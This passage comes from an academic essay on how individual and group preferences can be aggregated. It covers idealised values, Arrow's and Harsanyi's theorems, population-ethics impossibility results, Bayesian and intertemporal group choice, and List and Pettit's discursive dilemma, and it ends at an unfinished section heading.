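David Enoch developed this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We trust someone who reads a watch in good light because the time doesn't depend on her reading, and good light helps her get it right. If a person's preferences determine what is good for her, there is no independent fact of this kind, so it's unclear why better conditions should give better answers. Sobel replied in 2009 that information helps a person respond to what her options are really like. This is a good explanation of why Fred's volition is for box B. It is a weaker defence of extrapolating him for a thousand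 years, because the things he cares about may change in that time along with his knowledge of them.

Rosati herself suggested, in a 1996 paper, letting the person choose the conditions. What a person would want under ideal conditions counts only if she would care about those conditions now, when she is thinking calmly and clearly. Yudkowsky includes the same idea in CEV, which extrapolates people only in ways that they would want. This keeps authority with the actual person, but she may approve of two procedures that give different answers. She may also approve of none, for example because she wants to protect her religious faith from any argument against it. Asking an idealised version of her which procedure to use would raise the same question, because someone would first have to decide how to idealise her.

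In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) concludes that a person can't go on forever trying to approximate the self she would become in ideal conditions, and that she has to create herself, often in the here and now. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He doubts that there is one grand theory of morality for everyone to find, and expects that people will have to settle some questions by deciding. In the example, the woman can predict exactly how each order of visits would change her, but that doesn't settle which place she should visit first. If she chooses to start with the city, she will come to prefer the monastery partly because of that choice.

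## Building a group's preference from its members' preferences

A group's members can disagree, much as one person's possible future selves can. The most common view is that a group's preference is a function of its members' preferences, called an aggregation rule. The economist John Harsanyi held this view because he saw no place for the interests of a state apart from those of its citizens.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

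The obvious rule is majority voting. Suppose the three members of a village committee rank a library, a park and a pool:

- Priya: library, park, pool
- Tom: park, pool, library
- Lena: pool, library, park

Priya and Lena prefer the library to the park, Priya and Tom prefer the park to the pool, and Tom and Lena prefer the pool to the library. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A cycle lets a chair who knows the rankings choose the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the committee votes on the library and the park first and then puts the winner against the pool, it builds the pool. If it starts with the park and the pool, it builds the library.

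In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
- Social ordering: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
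- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each member ranks x and y.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Such a rule can use only each member's ranking, and Priya's ranking is the same whether she longs for a library or barely cares. Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because he thought comparing it between people had no meaning.

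The independence condition also excludes some of the information that rankings do contain. In a Borda count with four options, each voter gives four points to her first choice, three to her second, and so on. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed her order of A and B. A Borda count uses the number of options between A and B as a rough sign of how much a voter prefers one to the other, which independence rules out. Independence also has an advantage here, because without it the first voter could make A win by lying about where she ranks B.

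Rankings leave out facts about the options too. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and the group is considering moving some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is for it and Peter is against it, as they would be if Paul were the rich one. A rule based only on the pattern of preferences would have to judge both transfers alike. Arrow's conditions don't require this, because independence allows a rule to treat different pairs of options differently.

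### Ways around Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid the theorem is to give up unrestricted domain. Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama likes it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as his second choice. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes porridge less the further it is from that temperature. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the winner is the median voter's favourite, which for the bears is warm porridge. But this only works when everyone sees the options as lying along a single scale, and the committee members do not see the library, the park and the pool that way.

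Weakening transitivity helps less. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preference must be transitive but its indifference need not be, the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group prefers x to y whenever all the oligarchs do, and each oligarch can veto any group preference she opposes.

Members could grade the options instead of ranking them. Ordering the options by their median grade meets versions of all Arrow's conditions if the number of members is odd and they all mean the same thing by "good" and "poor". If their standards might differ in any way, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

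Amartya Sen found that the same impossibility holds when numerical utilities measure how strongly each member prefers one option to another, unless we can also compare those strengths between members.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, took a different approach, using preferences over lotteries. He assumed that every member satisfies the axioms of expected utility, that the group does too, and that a Pareto condition connects them. In its strong form, the condition is that if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it. The theorem is that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

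U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The strong condition makes all the weights positive. Harsanyi's original version required only that the group be indifferent when every member is, which allows zero or negative weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. Consider two ways of using a coin toss to share out fruit:

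1. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
2. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither has a preference between the two tosses, so by the Pareto condition the group has none either. The group values each toss at its expected utility. If two coconuts have a group utility of 0, then:

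U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry)

The first term on the right depends only on what Ann gets. When Bob's fruit stays the same, the Pareto condition makes the group agree with Ann about every lottery, so this term must be a fixed multiple of her utility. The second term is a multiple of Bob's for the same reason.

Harsanyi's theorem applies to one fixed set of preferences, so it does not need Arrow's independence condition, which limits how the group's ranking may change when members' preferences change. Mongin (1994) later proved a version that covers many possible sets of preferences. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so it does not cover members who disagree about them.

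Some critics reject the assumption that a group should maximise expected utility. If a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one of them outright. But a group that maximises expected utility and weighs the patients equally must be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing outright. In 1967, Peter Diamond argued from cases like this that the independence axiom of expected utility should not apply to a group.

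### The missing weights

The theorem proves that weights exist but does not say what they are. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose one of three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bob's utility, multiplied by ten | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| New sum | 1 | 10 | 6.6 |

The first sum picks C and the second picks B. Bob's preferences are the same in both cases, because multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change its owner's choices. If Ann's weight is 1, the group chooses C when Bob's weight is between 2/3 and 3/2, A when it is lower and B when it is higher.

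The theorem still rules out some group preferences. Ann and Bob both prefer C to a coin toss between A and B, which is worth only 0.5 to each of them, so the group must prefer C to the toss whatever the weights are. Depending on the weights, though, the group may prefer A or B to C.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparing people's utilities. John Broome argued that it presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey argued that we can derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who thinks the theorem neither presupposes nor yields them. On their reading, the weights convert Ann's and Bob's utilities into a third quantity, the utility of the group, and we add up only that quantity. Harsanyi himself thought that a rational group must act as if it compared its members' utilities, even if it lacks the facts to compare them objectively. This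 seems right, but a group that may act on any comparison it likes still has no particular preference between B and C.

Sen also objected that these utilities may not measure how well off people are. If they were the square roots of well-being, for example, adding them would favour giving two people 5 units of well-being each (a sum of about 4.5) over giving one person 10 and the other nothing (about 3.2), although total well-being is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting with a utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes and assuming that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The dispute matters less for what a group prefers than for utilitarianism, which is a theory of what is good, because a sum of square roots is still a sum of the group members' utilities.

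### Putting people on one scale

One proposal is to scale each person's utilities so that her best option gets 1 and her worst gets 0, and then add them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that only this rule satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions, in which the group's preference may depend on how strongly its members prefer things. In the example, the scaling undoes the multiplication by ten, and the rule picks C.

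However, the result depends on which options are on the list. If we add an option D, which Ann likes exactly as much as B and Bob hates, Ann's numbers do not change. But if D has a utility of −9 on Bob's original scale, his range becomes ten times as wide, and rescaling gives him 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0.96 for C. The totals are now 1.9 for A, 1 for B and 1.56 for C, so the group switches from C to A because of an option that nobody would choose. Bob has less influence over the choice among A, B and C because most of his range is now taken up by the gap between D and the other options. Dhillon and Mertens quote Arrow's view that any measure of strength must depend on comparisons with other options, and so must violate his independence condition. The rule also gives the same range to someone who cares deeply about the choice and to someone who hardly cares.

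Harsanyi proposed an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming Ann or Bob, with all of that person's tastes. Suppose that being Ann with outcome B is as good as being Bob with outcome A. If the observer would give up a chance of being Ann with A for an equal chance of being Bob with B, then B does more for Bob than A does for Ann. This method requires every observer to have the same preferences about whose life to live. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that critics have often disputed that assumption.

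Other proposals measure well-being more directly. One counts the smallest increases in pleasure a person can notice, so a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income. Another uses a physical quantity, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one condition we would have to help to do as much good as helping one person in another condition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method already assumes we should add up benefits to different people.

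Each of these methods requires a judgement that isn't part of Ann's or Bob's preferences, and reasonable people could choose different methods. So the group's preference depends on that judgement as well as on its members' preferences.

### Utility functions of organisations

A real organisation already has rules that determine how much each member counts. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, use those rules to work out a utility function for a firm in three steps:

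1. Turn each member's utility for a project into a probability that she approves it. Her judgement includes random error, so a project with utility u gets her approval with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).
2. Combine these probabilities according to the firm's rule. Under unanimity, every member must approve, so the probabilities are multiplied together if the errors are independent.
3. Find the utility function of a single person who would approve projects with the combined probability.

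For two members with utilities u and v, unanimity gives the firm a utility of:

−log(e⁻ᵘ + e⁻ᵛ + e⁻⁽ᵘ⁺ᵛ⁾)

This is close to the lowest of u, v and u + v. If both members are neutral about a project, each approves it half the time, the firm approves it a quarter of the time, and the firm's utility is about −1.1. If either member alone can approve a project, the firm's utility is instead close to the highest of the three.

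In one example, a firm has two members whose utilities for a gain of x are 5 + x and −5 + 3x. Both functions are straight lines, so both members are risk-neutral. The firm considers a bet that pays 10 or −10 with equal probability. Csaszar and Eklund calculate that if both members must approve, the firm values the bet the same as a certain loss of 2.5, and would need at least a 73 per cent chance of winning to accept it. If one member's approval is enough, the firm values the bet the same as a certain gain of 4.4, and needs only an 11 per cent chance of winning.

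This calculation applies the firm's utility function to each possible payment separately. If the members voted on the bet as a whole, each would value it the same as a guaranteed payment of 0, and so would the firm under either rule. The extra caution or boldness therefore depends on treating the firm as one person who weighs the possible payments. Such a firm also violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. If we raise the prize from 10 to 11, both members prefer the bet to a guaranteed 0, but the unanimity function still ranks the guaranteed 0 higher.

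The model is more convincing when members want opposite things. In an academic department where one faction wants theorists and the other wants empiricists, requiring unanimity favours candidates in the middle. In Csaszar and Eklund's example, even the most acceptable candidate has only about a 20 per cent chance of approval, so the department rarely hires anyone.

Csaszar and Eklund argue that Arrow's theorem is no obstacle because they describe the rule a firm actually uses rather than look for one that meets his conditions. They also avoid comparing how strongly members feel, since the size of a member's utilities reflects only how reliably she votes for what she prefers. They suggest testing the predictions by measuring group members' utilities in a laboratory. For now the method shows what a firm's preference would be under an assumed rule, and a different rule would give a firm with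 the same members a different preference.

### Who belongs to humanity

Humanity has no such rule, and its membership is also unclear. Arrow's framework begins with a fixed set of people, and Harsanyi's sum needs a utility for every member in every outcome. A committee can meet both requirements because its members are known, but many of humanity's choices affect who will exist. If one energy policy leads to a population of 8 billion in 2200 and another to 12 billion, mostly different people, the list of members depends on which policy we choose. Someone who exists under only one policy has no obvious utility for the other.

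If we counted only people alive now, the membership would be fixed, and each member could rank the two futures. But Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could amount to a dictatorship of the present. The people most affected by the policy would count only as far as people alive today care about them.

If we include everyone who might exist, we need a way to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose we can measure each person's welfare, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding up welfare ranks 10,000 people at level 1 above 100 people at level 90, which Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Averaging welfare avoids this, but it can rank adding one tortured person above adding many people with good lives. If we start with 100 people at 90, adding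 100 people at 80 lowers the average to 85, while adding one tortured person at −100 lowers it only to about 88.

### Impossible rankings of populations

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that these problems extend beyond sums and averages. According to Eckersley, Arrhenius's 2000 theorem shows that every complete and transitive ranking of populations has at least one of six troubling implications. These include the repugnant conclusion, a preference for adding tortured people, and the claim that no number of excellent new lives could make up for one person's life becoming slightly worse than neutral.

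A simpler theorem of his uses four conditions:

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any three levels of welfare and a group at the highest. If we add enough people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.
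- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

Together they produce a cycle. In the table, a million stands for however many people inequality aversion requires, and levels 1 to 3 count as very low.

| Population | Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| W: 1,000 people at 100 | | |
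| X: 1,000 people at 101 and a million at 1 | At least as good as W | Dominance addition |
| Y: 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good as X | Inequality aversion |
| Z: 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better than Y | Egalitarian dominance |
| W again | At least as good as Z | Quality |

The first three comparisons imply that Z is better than W, but the quality condition requires W to be at least as good as Z. So no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

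Eckersley concludes that computer systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a goal that ranks every pair of outcomes. He recommends either a ranking with gaps or a probability distribution over complete rankings, and proves how much uncertainty each would need. A ranking with gaps must leave at least two of the cycle's four comparisons open, because transitivity would fill in a single gap from the other three. With probabilities, every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the chances of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a 25 per cent chance or more of being broken.

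He thinks learning the goal from human judgements would not avoid the problem, because people's judgements about pairs of populations reflect the same conflicting principles. He accepts that a system with gaps in its goal still needs a way to act when it reaches one, such as asking for supervision or looking for a clearly better option.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than Eckersley's. It shows that anyone who accepts all four conditions cannot rank every population, but someone who rejects one of them may be able to rank them all. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, defends the repugnant conclusion, which conflicts with the quality condition. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one such answer into a system while people disagree so much about which condition to reject. This reason for caution about humanity's preference comes more from the disagreement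 between people than from the theorem. If Huemer ranks Z above W and someone else ranks W above Z, both may have complete preferences, but combining them still requires weights that neither person's preferences provide.

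## Groups whose members differ in beliefs or patience

Even when the members of a group agree on who belongs to it and how much each of them counts, differences in belief or patience can prevent the group from having a fixed utility function, unless one member decides everything. Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums of utilities assumes that everyone gives each event the same probability, but people who want the same things often disagree about how to get them. They can also differ in patience, so that one would wait a year for a larger reward and another would not.

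### A duel that both sides want

In Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, a rational agent has a utility for every outcome and its own probability for every event, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob are rational in this sense and are considering a duel. The winner gets a utility of 1 and the loser −2, and if either refuses, both get 0. Each puts his or her own chance of winning at 0.9, and so expects:

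0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

Both duelists prefer fighting to refusing, so by the Pareto condition the group does too. But their utilities add up to −1 whoever wins. A group that weighs them equally therefore expects −1 from the duel, whatever it believes about the result, and should prefer refusing.

Changing the weights or the group's belief doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the group puts Ann's chance of winning at 0.8. If the loser got −8 instead of −2, Ann and Bob would each still expect a gain of 0.1 and accept the bet. The group would expect −0.8 for Ann and −6.2 for Bob, so it would reject the bet under any positive weights. For any group probability between 0.1 and 0.9, some stakes produce the same conflict. A probability outside that range would be more extreme than either member's, so the group has to adopt one member's belief exactly.

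If the group adopts Ann's beliefs, it expects 0.7 for her and −1.7 for Bob from the original duel, and accepts only if her weight is more than 2.4 times his. If her stakes were a tenth as large and his were unchanged, both would still accept, but the group would accept only if her weight were more than 24 times his. The required ratio grows without limit as Ann's stakes shrink, so the group will accept every such duel only if Bob's weight is zero.

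### The impossibility theorems

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that a group's decision procedure can meet four conditions only if its rule for combining beliefs copies the beliefs of one member. The group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. The rule for combining beliefs must respect unanimity. The whole procedure must also be Pareto optimal, meaning that it never chooses an option when every member would prefer another.

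Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, took the members' preferences as fixed, so he needed no assumption about how the group's preference would change if theirs did. If the group is rational in Savage's sense and meets a weak Pareto condition, one member is a dictator. Under the strong Pareto condition even a dictatorship fails, because when the dictator is indifferent between two options, another member's preference should decide. No group preference then satisfies both requirements unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

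These results rely on a technical assumption, roughly that no member's probabilities or utilities are a mixture of the other members'. Without it, dictatorship may not follow for some groups. Mongin later observed that some writers responded to the theorems by giving up the Pareto condition, and others by giving up the requirement that the group be rational in Savage's sense.

### A weaker Pareto condition

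Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, weaken the Pareto condition. The duel comes from their paper, which uses slightly different numbers. Ann and Bob agree to fight only because they have opposite wishes and contradictory beliefs. Their chances of winning can't both be 0.9, so at least one of them is overconfident. Gilboa and colleagues call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, a term they take from Mongin. They claim only that it gives the group no reason to prefer the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

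Their weaker condition covers only options for which the members agree on the probability of every outcome. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

A condition about agreed probabilities can settle what the group should believe even when its members disagree. The proof starts from events that every member considers as likely as not. Each member is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues show that the group can match its members in all such cases only by averaging their probabilities.

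A group that averages Ann's and Bob's beliefs equally puts Ann's chance of winning at 0.5. By that estimate, each of them has an expected utility of −0.5, so the group prefers refusal whatever positive weights it gives their utilities. However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows one member to have all the weight.

The weaker condition can also go wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes a problem that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance, in which members agree on a probability only because each has different private information. Suppose someone tosses two coins and shows one to Ann and the other to Bob. Each gives a probability of one half to the coins matching, so the condition makes the group do the same, even though together they have seen both coins and could work out the answer. Averaging beliefs also fits badly with learning from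 evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group that updates its beliefs correctly has to combine its members' beliefs by a geometric average instead of an arithmetic one.

### Weights that follow the evidence

The other response is to keep the full Pareto condition and give up the fixed utility function. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what policy two parties should choose for a machine that will act for both. He assumes that each knows the other's beliefs and that neither wants to revise her own in response.

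Before the machine has observed anything, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of what each party expects, with each expectation calculated from that party's own beliefs. An expectation is itself a sum over everything the machine might observe. So after an observation o, the machine should choose the action that maximises:

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o]

Here w₁ is the first party's starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability she gave to the observation, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility she would now expect from the action. In effect, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. Suppose Ann and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and an event occurs that Ann had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, so after rescaling Ann's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. If a second event occurs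 to which they had given the same probabilities as the first, her weight rises to about 0.99. If they had agreed about every probability, the weights would never have changed and the policy would maximise Harsanyi's weighted sum.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green.

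| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight for Alice below 1/3: Bob gets the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed weight between 1/3 and 2/3: they share it | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed weight above 2/3: Alice gets the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Weights that shift with the colour | 27 | 27 |

Both parties prefer the last policy to sharing, and Critch proves that no fixed weights can produce it, however the robot breaks ties. He compares the policy to a bet that the robot settles. The policy favours the better predictor because both parties wanted it to beforehand, each expecting to win.

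This puts Critch at odds with Gilboa and colleagues. The bet on the cake has the same structure as the duel, since the total utility is 30 whoever wins and 40 if they share. A group that averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs and gave the two people equal weight would share the cake. A machine that followed Critch's rule would give one of them the whole cake, and would also arrange Ann and Bob's duel. Critch's rule suits parties who must agree before the machine exists and could otherwise each build their own, because a policy that both find worse gives them less reason to cooperate. It is less convincing as an account of what is good for the group, since at least one party will be disappointed for a reason an outsider could have foreseen.

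Critch points out that a single agent could follow the same policy, but it would have to believe that a hidden coin had determined both how the world works and whose utility function is correct. No such coin exists, but he suggests that a person unconsciously balancing several outlooks might experience a shift in weight between them as finding the answer to a moral question.

The rule doesn't determine the starting weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them. Even a policy that ignores Bob completely is Pareto optimal. The parties may also gain by misreporting their beliefs. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should learn from him before betting against him.

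### Members who differ in patience

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A person with discount factor δ values a payoff of x that is t periods away at δᵗ · x. She never changes her mind merely because time passes. If she prefers 10 today to 13.5 tomorrow, she also prefers 10 in 100 days to 13.5 in 101 days.

A group of such people can lack this consistency. Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.9 and Bob has one of 0.5, they get equal utility from any given payoff, and the group averages their valuations.

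| Payoff | Ann | Bob | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13.5 next period | 12.15 | 6.75 | 9.45 |
| 10 in period ten | 3.49 | 0.010 | 1.75 |
| 13.5 in period eleven | 4.24 | 0.007 | 2.12 |

Ann would wait in both cases, and Bob would take the 10 in both. The group takes the 10 when the choice is immediate. When the choice is ten periods away, it plans to wait, because Bob cares so little about anything that distant that Ann's preference decides. When period ten arrives, the group faces the immediate choice again. If it still weighs its members equally, it abandons its plan and takes the 10.

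Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if members differ in patience, any method of combining their utility functions that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator must be time-inconsistent. They call a group time-consistent if postponing two sequences of payoffs by the same length of time never changes which it prefers, and if periods in which the sequences are identical don't affect its preference. They note that periods correspond to the uncertain events in Mongin's theorem, and discount factors to the probabilities, although neither theorem follows from the other.

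One remedy is to give the group a single discount factor, such as the average, 0.7. It would then prefer 10 at any date to 13.5 one period later. But in the 2011 version of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv show that such a group sometimes rejects a change that all its members want. For example, a change might add 48 now, take away 140 next period and add 100 in the period after that. Ann values it at 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 and Bob at 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, but the group values it at 48 − 98 + 49 = −1.

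Majority voting doesn't always settle the choice either. Jackson and Yariv take three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a plan A that pays the same amount in each of three periods. Plan B pays 1 more than A in the first period, 6 less in the second and 6 more in the third, while plan C pays 2 more, 6 less and 3 more. The least and most patient voters prefer B to A, the two less patient voters prefer C to B, and the two more patient voters prefer A to C. Each plan therefore loses to another, and the voter with the middle discount factor doesn't decide the result, unlike the median voter in the porridge example.

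### Keeping to a plan

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can keep to its plans after all. They separate three properties:

- Stationarity: at a given date, postponing two options equally doesn't change which is preferred.
- Time invariance: the group judges the future in the same way at every date.
- Time consistency: the group never overturns its own plan merely because time has passed.

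Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it has to choose between time invariance and time consistency. It keeps to its plans if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor in every period. Ann's share of the total weight then grows from 0.5 to 0.997 by period ten, and the group values 13.5 one period later at about 12.1, so it waits as planned.

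This rule resembles Critch's, except that the weights change as time passes rather than as new observations arrive. Each rule changes the weights just enough to keep the group on the course it initially ranked highest. Once the group has its starting weights, it can have a definite preference between whole policies, even though it cannot apply one fixed set of weights afresh at each decision.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) assigned different discount factors to some participants and asked others to choose payoffs for them. Three quarters of these planners favoured the present in the way that Ann and Bob's group does, and less than 2 per cent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the planners chose once between fixed sequences of payoffs and could not reconsider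 a plan. The experiment is good evidence that people who choose for a mixed group violate stationarity, but it doesn't show whether they would break their plans.

Revising the weights disadvantages impatient members. Pakhnin (2021) explains in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that the most patient member's weight approaches 1 in the long run, however small the difference in patience. If the members divide goods among themselves, everyone else's share shrinks towards zero. Such differences are common. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences between people in the same country accounted for 86.5 per cent of the variation in patience.

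Whether a group should revise its members' weights depends partly on whether the members stay the same. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who revised the weights would leave the money where it was, but one who kept them equal would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would find unfair.

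In their second example, a country finds enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract, and they differ in how much they care about their descendants. Each generation decides again based on its own balance of opinion, and earlier generations are no longer there to insist on the original plan. Millner and Heal think fixed weights describe such a country better, but they don't claim that it ought to decide this way. Humanity resembles the country more than the twins, because its long-term plans depend on people who had no part in making them.

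## Groups as agents with preferences of their own

People often say that a company wants more market share, or that a country wants access to the sea, without asking the employees or the citizens. If such statements can be literally true, some groups are group agents, meaning that we can describe the group itself as having goals and acting on them. A group agent might have a goal that no rule would produce from its members' wishes, or even one that every member rejects.

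### The discursive dilemma

A court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. The three judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

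Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote the judges accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this problem the discursive dilemma. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the premises and apply the law to the results, but not if they vote only on the conclusion.

A group can differ from its members even more than this. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise is accepted by two of the three employees, so if the company decides by majority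 vote on each premise, it will buy a guard that all its owners oppose.

This company breaks the Pareto condition because it approves a sacrifice that all three employees vote against. Nor do their votes on the sacrifice determine its decision. If all three had thought the danger trivial, they would have cast the same votes, but the company would have refused the sacrifice. The decision does depend on what the members think about the premises, so the example supports a modest version of the claim that groups have goals of their own, in which a group's goal depends on its members' reasons as well as their wishes.

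### List and Pettit's theorem

Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit consider any procedure that turns the members' judgments on a set of connected propositions into judgments for the group. They want the group's judgments to be complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). They place three conditions on the procedure:

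- Universal domain: it works for every combination of rational judgments that the members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: if the same members accept two propositions, the group treats both propositions alike.

Their theorem is that no procedure can meet these conditions and always give the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

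The court example shows why. "There was a valid contract", "he breached it" and "he is not liable" each have two supporters. Under anonymity it doesn't matter which two, so systematicity requires the court to treat all three propositions alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that he is liable. But his liability implies that there was a valid contract, which the court has rejected. A similar pattern exists for any group of two or more people.

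The result resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings. According to a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, neither theorem is a trivial consequence of the other.

### How a group can reason consistently

Real groups do hold consistent views. List and Pettit describe four workable ways to do so, each of which gives up one of the requirements.

Members may discuss the matter until their views converge, though they don't need to agree completely. It is enough if they can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that person's.

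A group can also give one person or a small board the authority to decide, perhaps only when the majority's judgments conflict. List and Pettit think company directors often have this role, unless the shareholders revolt.

A third way is to give some propositions priority. The members vote on those and derive the rest, as the court does when it votes on contract and breach. But people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. Someone certain that the employees should keep their pay rise could reason backwards and conclude that the danger isn't serious.

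Finally, the group can choose to accept only propositions that nearly all its members accept. If there are k propositions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The court considers three propositions, so it would need more than two thirds of its judges, which means all three. It would then reach no judgment on contract, breach or liability. List and Pettit warn that a group that requires this much agreement will usually be unable to get anything done.

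These choices matter more when a group makes decisions over time. Suppose a political party promises tax cuts in January and higher defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Even if most members oppose cuts, the party has to accept them or revise an earlier promise. Two parties whose members hold the same opinions in September could therefore reach different decisions if they had made different promises. This is a better reason to say that a group has views of its own than the single vote about the guard, since the group's past decisions can constrain members who had no part in them.

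### A causal test for group agents

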